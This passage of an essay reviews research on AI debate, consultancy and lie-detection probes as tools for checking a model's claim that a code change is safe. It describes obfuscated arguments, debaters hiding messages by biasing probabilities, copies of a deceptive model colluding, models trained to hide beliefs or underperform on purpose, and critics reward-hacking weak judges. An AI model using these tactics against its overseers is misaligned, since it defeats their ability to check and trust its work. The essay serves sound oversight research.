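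In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what a debate can settle. The original proof covered problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (a class called PSPACE). With saved copies, Barnes and Christiano extended this to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long (NEXP). Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For real debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only what the debater could verify with its own computing resources. An obfuscated argument survives cross-examination because a model that doesn't know which of its steps is false can answer questions about all of them without contradicting itself.

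Getting the model to commit to a meaning is also not evidence that its claim is true. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, clarifying questions can guide later checks but add nothing to the evidence value.

### Experiments with one model and a weaker judge

The engineer has to think of her own questions, whereas in Barnes and Christiano's procedure an opponent as capable as the model asks them. Researchers have studied her situation under the name consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and a less informed judge asks questions before deciding.

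In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of two answers, and half the time that answer was wrong. The consultant could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Most consultants and judges were students with competitive debating experience, but GPT-4 was the consultant in some sessions.

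*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the consultant and people and AI models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, and covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of its judges started with a false belief about the topic.

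| Experiment | Consultant | Judge | Accuracy without the consultant | Accuracy with the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 51% | 49% |

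The first two rows don't show how much better the human consultants lied than GPT-4. Judges rejected GPT-4's wrong answers 87% of the time but accepted its right answers only 74% of the time. Its lies were clumsy, and a judge who caught one could be sure the answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could never remove all doubt. Judges were therefore about 5.7 times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one. Human consultants who defended wrong answers fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half of the human consultants were defending wrong answers, as the design intended, judges accepted about 88% of the true answers, so they were only 2.2 times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one. As models become better at arguing for false answers, the engineer should expect to learn less from questioning them.

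Khan and colleagues found direct evidence of this trend. They made their consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judges became less accurate because this helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

The judges' mistakes in these experiments came mostly from not seeing the right evidence. In 52% of the mistaken judgments in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge could not get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This was also the most common failure that Khan and colleagues found. The engineer has an advantage because she can open any file in the code herself, but she loses it if she reads only the excerpts the model chooses.

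Questioning can also make a judge too confident. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. After questioning a human consultant, judges scored worse on average than if they had given each answer 50% at the start and stopped. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy, compared with 9.9% after a debate between two models.

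### When the model chooses its own answer

Researchers assigned the answers in all of these experiments, but the payments model is defending one that it chose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to this case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran consultancies on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and reading comprehension, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and mostly weaker models as judges. They separately analysed the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it would have picked itself.

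The judges were equally convinced by the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their acceptance was no evidence that it was right. On the tasks with neither images nor a hidden text, the consultant picked the right answer 84% of the time, so the answers the judges accepted would be right only about 84% of the time.

This is worse than the results for assigned answers, and Kenton and colleagues suggest a reason. When a model chooses its own answer, its mistakes are usually on hard questions, which a weaker judge is also likely to get wrong. With assigned answers, the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer to an easy question, and the judge can catch it.

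Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round of questioning and three. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead added a second consultant, on programming contest problems. In these preliminary runs, a larger judge did no better with two independent one-sided transcripts than with one, and a smaller judge did significantly worse. Fresh copies of the model are therefore more useful to the engineer for comparing specific answers than for repeating the case for safety.

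Better questioning might still work, since most of the judges in these experiments had no special training and none of the experiments used saved copies. But going by these results, the model's good answers to all the engineer's questions give her little reason to approve the change.

### Consistent false answers

A false answer can be part of a story that contains no contradictions. Carro and colleagues required consultants defending a false statement to stick to one coherent line of argument, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

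In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a more troubling case they called the human simulator, a model that answers each question with what a person would believe instead of with its own information. Training could produce one unintentionally because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, when nobody knows the right answer, human supervisors tend to reward whatever sounds plausible to them.

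If the payments model worked this way, it would describe the code as the engineer would understand it after a careful reading. Its answers would agree across paraphrases, negations and saved copies because they would all come from one coherent picture of the code. But they would also be wrong wherever she would be wrong, which is where she most needs help.

A dispute about finding truth inside models shows how little consistency can settle. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, without giving it any correct answers. The probe reads the activations for a question followed by "Yes" and for the same question followed by "No", and gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

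(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as in the negation check. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reduce the contrast-consistent search loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives "yes" a probability p⁺ of 1 and "no" a probability p⁻ of 0 for questions with that property, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe doesn't track whether the answers are true.

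They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probes could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many learned to detect the added word instead. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion. In another test, they stated in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes then predicted her wrong answers on that topic while remaining accurate on others.

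The Alice results resemble the human simulator, because the probe picks up what someone else believes. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the test with the stated opinion, the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people, and each set could be internally consistent. Adding more consistency rules would then not identify what the model itself has learned.

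Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that a model may contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. They doubt there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, accepts their point that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

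In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary probe trained on correct answers worked well throughout, but someone had to supply those answers. The engineer can likewise ask questions whose answers she can check and would probably have guessed wrong. Suppose a colleague has found that a library in production does not behave as documented. A human simulator would repeat the documentation, because that is what she would believe. A model that reports its own information might describe what the library actually does, if it has seen enough evidence. A right answer would be some evidence that the model is not just telling her what she believes, though a wrong one could be honest ignorance.

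## Having a second model dispute the argument

All the checks so far require the engineer to decide where to look, although the model can probably navigate the code much better than she can. She could instead ask a second model of similar ability to argue that the change is unsafe, and then judge the dispute. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems.

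In a recursive debate, one model divides its claim into smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks one to dispute as false, and the first model divides that one the same way. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If every claim has ten parts, four rounds narrow a 10,000-step argument to a single step.

The judge reads very little, but the opponent has to choose the right part in every round. An opponent that can identify the false step can lead the judge to it, but one that has to guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending there. The judge will then almost always see a true step and side with the wrong model.

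### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people. The debaters argued over physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, recruited online, often paid little attention or reasoned poorly. Later judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

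The debaters' arguments formed trees. Each tree had an answer at the top, such as "it speeds up", and subquestions below it whose answers together implied the top answer. Each of those answers had its own subquestions. A dishonest tree had to contain a flaw, either an answer that didn't follow from the ones below it or an answer that was plainly worse than the honest alternative. Finding the flaw seemed to require checking every node. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

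A dishonest debater can build such a tree without knowing where its flaw is. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

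A version in formal logic shows why the flaw becomes so hard to find. Suppose F is false and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the implication fails, and if A is false, the claim that A is true fails. (In formal logic, a false statement implies anything.)

The debater can now support either claim, X, with another unsettled statement, B. The two new claims are that B implies X, and that "B implies X" implies X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims but never adds a second false one. After 13 levels there are 8,192 claims and one of them is false. To find it, the honest debater would have to settle 13 statements that the dishonest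 debater chose because they were hard to settle.

### Why the honest debaters could not locate the flaw

Each debater can claim that the other's argument tree must contain an error somewhere. This would matter less if honest arguments were short enough for the judge to check in full.

However, the honest trees were also long. Two already had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in. They were fragile too, since an error in any one of many nodes could undermine the conclusion. The largest disagreement at the bottom of these trees was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. Even that might not be enough, because a conclusion that needs 30 independent claims, each 99% likely, is only 74% likely.

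In another honest tree, about icebergs, the answer was right, but the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one node. The tree's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it, and that part of the argument needed rebuilding.

The honest debaters couldn't find the flaw because they had reached their own answer by a different route. Knowing why an answer is right doesn't necessarily help find the flaw in a long argument for a different answer, just as a primality test shows that RSA-2048 has factors but not what they are. Barnes and Christiano also describe a less obvious case, in which the honest debater would have noticed a flaw in the honest argument if there were one. That is good evidence for the argument, but the debater may have no way to convince the judge of it, because a dishonest debater can say "I would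 have noticed" as easily as "it is too complex to explain".

These experiments show that the problem can arise in ordinary language, but not how often. Barnes and Christiano report no success rates, and according to a reply under their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters might also have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain.

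### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by giving the opponent an easier job. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent is an estimator, which doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the claim in dispute.
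2. The prover states whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one part, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that part.
5. Once a part is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses that amount if it named the wrong one.

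The prover can also earn smaller rewards along the way. It earns one at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's initial view. In later rounds, it earns one by predicting which way the estimator's probabilities will change, which discourages the estimator from quietly changing its position. The possible rewards grow each round.

Suppose the payments model divides the new code into ten parts and claims that each is safe. One part is unsafe, but neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being safe and the whole change a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent because the estimator also states that exactly one part is unsafe. Whichever part the prover picks is probably safe, in which case the estimator's 90% is off by only 1/10.

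If the prover divides that part into ten in the same way, the estimator gives each smaller part a 99% chance, and its error is now typically 1/100. If the judge checks one of these parts after the prover has said the estimate is too low, the prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying the estimate is too high also averages zero.

Under the older rules, an opponent in this position would have had to guess where the flaw was, and the prover would have won 99% of the time. Here the estimator reports that it can't locate the flaw, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

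A prover with information about the flaw's location could use it to beat these probabilities. The protocol therefore needs an estimator that has somewhat more computing power than the prover and can consult the prover's own answers. The estimator can then lower its probability for any part that the prover would treat as suspicious.

### Stable arguments

An estimator can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose all ten parts are safe, but a dishonest estimator again claims that exactly one is unsafe and that it can't tell which. It gives the true conclusion, that all ten are safe, a probability of 0%, yet its estimate for each part is off by only 10 percentage points. An honest prover can correct a large error about the conclusion only if that error forces a reasonably large error about some part.

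Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if it has this property. Let z be the correct answers to the parts, and let M(z) be the conclusion that follows from them. Let z′ be a random set of answers in which each part is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may depend on one another in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

The number ρ limits the total error that small errors in an argument's parts can cause in its conclusion, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

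The main example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that it works. To overturn the majority, at least 150 of those 600 must be wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number wrong is at most 600ε, so the chance that 150 or more are wrong is at most 600ε/150, or 4ε. If exactly 150 of the 600, chosen at random, are wrong, then each study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always fails, which reaches this limit. Therefore, ρ is 4.

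If a conclusion needs all q of its parts and one part, chosen at random, is wrong, then each part is wrong with probability 1/q but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is at least q. It can't be higher, because if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most qε. The ten-part safety argument therefore has a ρ of 10. A bare majority is also unstable. If 50 of 99 studies support a claim, one error among those 50 overturns it, and ρ is 50.

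The exact definition of stability matters. An earlier version of the paper defined it using the conditional probability that a part is wrong given the other answers, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each part's overall probability of being wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who did not write the paper, found and fixed the error.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

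The corrected theorem gives the prover's average payoff in a debate of depth d:

- Completeness: if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the payoff, averaged over all questions, to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that can be made small at a cost in computing power.

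If η is small enough to ignore, a prover that answers 70% of questions correctly gets at most about 70% of the payoff guaranteed to a fully honest prover. Training that increases the payoff should therefore favour true answers. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable, so a deceptive prover gains nothing on average from making its argument fragile.

This result is about training on many questions, and it doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict on any one of them. The engineer could reasonably put more trust in a model trained this way, but a single debate would not settle whether her code is safe.

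The estimator may also need a great deal of computing power. In the proof, its size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. With two parts per round, 2^(3q) is 64. With ten parts, it is more than a billion. The error η must also be small compared with the honest payoff. If ρ is 4 and d is 4, that payoff is only 1/1,024, so 1/η² is at least in the millions. In practice a prover would have to divide its claims into very few parts at a time.

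The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It builds one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and nobody has those answers. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find a good enough estimator.

### True answers with only unstable arguments

Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether they are honestly complex or strategically obfuscated, even if both debaters have the right answer.

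This is a serious drawback in the engineer's case, because an honest model might well have a 10,000-step argument for a large code change in which every step matters. Rejecting that argument protects her from a hidden flaw, but she would get the same protection by rejecting every answer that appeals to complexity.

The drawback is smaller if the prover can find a different argument, since only one has to be stable. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a large set of tests that together make a failure unlikely, rather than relying on any single test. They also suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debating only the rest. This would work well for questions that are either precise enough to prove or loose enough to have a stable argument, but the payments question seems to fall in between. One overlooked case makes the safety claim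 false, but some steps depend on judgments about customers that nobody can write in Lean.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a better protocol could avoid this drawback. In its simpler protocol, the prover divides its claim into parts, and the opponent either wins the debate by showing that the division is too sensitive to small errors or picks a part to dispute.

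In the drug example, suppose the prover claims that 600 of the 900 studies are sound and find the drug effective, but no more than 450 meet both conditions. At least 150 of the 600 claims must then be false, so an opponent that picks one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false one. If the prover claims 50 studies out of 99, a single false claim could remove the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let the opponent object to the argument instead.

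The 1 in 4 chance matches the stability value of 4. Li and colleagues prove that, for any way of combining the parts, an opponent that picks parts with suitable probabilities has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. Over d rounds, its chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. Obfuscation doesn't help the prover, because the opponent doesn't need any idea where the flaw is.

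If ρ is 4 at each of four levels, the opponent succeeds in at least one of every 256 debates on average, and 766 debates give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If every claim needs all ten of its parts, the opponent may succeed in only one of every 10,000 debates, and the same 95% chance takes about 30,000. Reading all of the engineer's 10,000 steps would take less work than running that many debates.

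The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each question separately. If the answer is false and the opponent follows its instructions, enough repeated debates will almost certainly expose it, whatever the prover does. However, the protocol accepts the same class of stable arguments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't assume anything about how their answers relate. If the best available argument has stability value ρ at every level, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw.

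### Writing out every step

Unstable arguments cause difficulty because the opponent has to choose among parts that it can't settle. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, avoids this by having the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all the steps and points to one it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step and decides the debate by whether it is correct.

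*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an account of the protocol by its developers, explains that the honest side needs little more computation than carrying out the argument takes, even against an opponent that works much longer. When each step has a definite answer, the argument's fragility doesn't matter, because a capable opponent can check every step and defeat the argument even if only one step in 10,000 is false.

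If the model is right that length is the only obstacle, this is the most useful form of debate for the engineer. She can have the model write all 10,000 steps to a file, ask a second model which step is most clearly false, and check that step herself. If she confirms the error, the argument fails.

The judge may have to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at about log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation made of s simple logical operations. The judge reads the location of the disputed operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. That comes to 17 bits for 10,000 operations and 23 for a million. A step in an argument about payments takes far more thought to judge than a logical operation, but the engineer would still have to judge only one.

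The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and the main weakness of full-transcript debate is that the prover's record is as long as the computation itself. If a model judges the code safe because of patterns it learned in training, explaining that judgment in steps small enough for a person to follow might take a record as long as its training data, which no model could write out. The debaters would then have to go back to dividing claims and exploring only some of the parts, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

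*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a partial remedy, in which the opponent invents a similar problem whose answer it already has. Suppose a prover claims it can tell which ranges of numbers contain a factor of a huge number. The opponent can multiply two large primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the prover where the factors of the product lie. If the copy can't answer, the prover's claim looks doubtful. This doesn't work for problems where making up an example together with its solution is as hard as solving one. Someone also has to show that the invented problem is no harder than the original.

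If the second model reads the whole argument and finds no error, this supports the argument only if the model would probably have found one. The engineer could test this in the same way, by planting realistic flaws in 20 copies of similar code and arguments. If the model finds 16 of them, then a report of no flaws in the new change reduces the odds of a flaw there by a factor of five. If it finds only 2, the same report reduces the odds by a factor of about 1.1, which is very little evidence. As with the false steps her colleague planted, a deceptive model might hide its flaws better than the ones she planted.

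### Steering the judge towards a different conclusion

Even when a debate leads the judge to the right verdict, a debater may have influenced what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can show this with accurate evidence. But it can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the debate is not about.

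They analyse this mathematically in a version of full-transcript debate for steps with uncertain answers. The debater gives a probability for each step, and the opponent can object if it is too far off. The method also requires that small errors in the steps don't change the result too much. A debater can hide one of two messages by shifting every probability slightly, up for one message and down for the other. If each shift is small enough, the opponent has no reason to object, and the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its proper value.

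The biases can still add up. The information they reveal about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the bias and T is the number of steps, until the message is fully revealed. With the protocol's settings, the proof requires Δ to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T would reach 1 only after about 6 million steps. A debater writing in ordinary language could probably reveal the message much faster, because its choice of which true facts to mention reveals far more than a tiny shift in a number.

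Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also object to a bias that persists over many steps. Averaging over the last 100 steps can detect a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single-step check can detect. In their analysis, a debater with a persistent bias above the detectable size wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. However, the judge has to do more work, and a small enough bias still goes undetected.

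The analysis measures what someone could infer from the debate, not what a real judge would come to believe, and it includes no experiments. In practice, if a debate convinces the engineer that the code is unsafe, and most of the evidence happens to concern faults in one supplier's database, she should reject the change but investigate the supplier separately before replacing it.

### Tests with trained models

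Few experiments have trained models to debate, and those discussed here did not test whether training defeats obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long texts and used a stronger model in place of the human judge.

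The training mostly failed. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed. In one debate between trained 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

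Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable through ordinary training, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. I don't think the experiment can show this, because models that can't divide a claim sensibly are not a fair test of the protocol. Guan and Hou list the small models as a limitation. They also kept the debates shallow and did not construct arguments with hidden flaws, so their result does not show whether the protocol protects against obfuscation.

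The most encouraging result comes from a much simpler form of debate that doesn't divide claims into parts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model wrote solutions and also learned to argue, as a critic, that a solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and one critique and decided whether the final answer was correct.

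| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Developers without an answer key can't avoid this by stopping training at the peak, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

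The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, acknowledges that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

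Brown-Cohen and Kenton would let the model lie when it acts as critic, because the critiques are only used to improve training. Once the model is in use, developers use only its first solution. But the engineer would be relying on the critic's objections, so she should require the critic to name a specific step, and ignore how serious it says the flaw is until she has checked that step.

She might also use models not trained to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate helped when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs that benefited included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, so the weaker judges were still strong models. Kenton and colleagues summarise the condition differently, saying that debate helped only when the critic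 was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An engineer who knows little about payments may therefore gain less from a debate than a colleague who knows the system well.

Debate works only if both models are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. If the payments model is deceptive, a second copy of it might leave the real flaw alone and object to something harmless. A model from another developer is a safer opponent, though it could still miss the same flaw if both models were trained on similar data.

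## Looking for evidence inside the model

All the checks so far use what models write, and a deceptive model that can predict a check can write text that passes it. It may have less control over its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. If these differ between honest and deceptive answers, the engineer could learn something that the text doesn't show.

Someone examining a model wants to know whether it represents its own answer as false, whether the reasons it gives produced that answer, and whether it has a simpler reason that it isn't giving. Lie detectors test for the first, with mixed results. Researchers can sometimes settle the second on short problems by tracing the model's computation. There is no good tool for the third, although it is the question raised most directly when a model uses complexity as an excuse.

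Most of these methods require access to the model's internals. The engineer has that access when she runs an open-weight model herself. With a commercial model, only the developer has it, so the engineer must rely on the developer's findings and on methods that need only text.

### How a deception probe works

The standard design for a probe that detects deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they insert the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They record the model's activations at one layer for each token, or piece of a word, but leave out the last five tokens so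 that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true. Because the reply is the same, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

The probe then learns a weight for each activation, so that

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. To score a new answer, researchers average the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They usually set the threshold for raising an alarm so that about 1% of replies to ordinary requests would exceed it.

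Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model playing a trading assistant conceals that it acted on an illegal tip. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in a role-playing test. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, which don't depend on the threshold, but anyone who uses a probe has to choose one.

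### Other kinds of lies

The same probe did much worse on a wider range of lies. Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with the model Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689. It ranged from 0.984, where a prompt told the model outright to lie, to 0.374, where the model had a role that put it under pressure to deny a known fact. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the lies as more honest than the truths.

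The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one test, a customer asked a model playing a Boeing spokesperson whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a likely reason for such failures. On examples like those used in training, probes for four sizes of Gemma 3 reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes performed nearly the same on these examples as on real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively for the largest model. They may therefore have detected the instruction to deceive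 rather than the deception itself. A payments model that had learned to hide flaws would have no such instruction in its prompt.

The activations seem to contain useful information about each kind of lie, but the pattern apparently differs from one kind to another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six types of probe on four sets of lies by the model Mistral Small. Probes trained on part of a set averaged an AUROC of 0.93 on that set, while probes trained on other lies had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48.

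Training a probe on more varied data can help. When Kumar had the largest Gemma model answer in the style of a pirate, a poet or a robot, an ordinary probe's performance fell to chance. A probe trained on four such styles averaged 0.983 on four others. Natarajan and colleagues raised their average from 0.689 to 0.797 by matching the probe to the type of deception, although they chose the best match after seeing the results.

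FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring a model's text has structural limits and that methods using its internal representations are more promising. Results within single datasets give this view some support. But a developer who wanted a probe to detect when a model falsely uses complexity as an excuse would first need a good collection of reliably labeled examples.

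### Models that learned to lie in training

Most of these tests used a prompt to set up the lie. Cooney and colleagues also built 13 models, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that had learned to conceal something without being prompted. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to hide this. It used the feminine verb form when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked about the assumption directly, it said that it had no information about the user's gender. Another did badly on purpose at mathematics questions in English and denied it.

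The table compares four detectors on both kinds of lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies set up by a prompt | Balanced accuracy, lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
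| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the model's written reasoning and its answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The last row overstates how well a judge can catch lies by reading the reasoning. To be sure that the models were lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so the judge could see it too. A model that left the belief out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

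Part of the first probe's decline came from its threshold. Its AUROC on the learned lies was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information that was lost by using a threshold set on ordinary replies. The "did you lie?" probe still did well, at 0.85, when an ordinary Qwen model was prompted to keep the user's gender secret. Its lower score on the trained models therefore seems to come from the training rather than the type of secret.

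Cooney and colleagues tested the four detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. All four were better at detecting lies set up by a prompt in more capable models. This is encouraging, but they did not test whether the trend also holds for lies learned in training. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they could still contribute to a wider audit.

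### Asking the model about its own answer

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, November 2025) compared probes with simpler methods in five settings where Claude models made false statements despite evidence that they had the right information. In one setting, the researchers trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple code and to deny that the instructions existed. This setting resembles a hidden flaw in the payments code, because the model has information that its overseer can't read.

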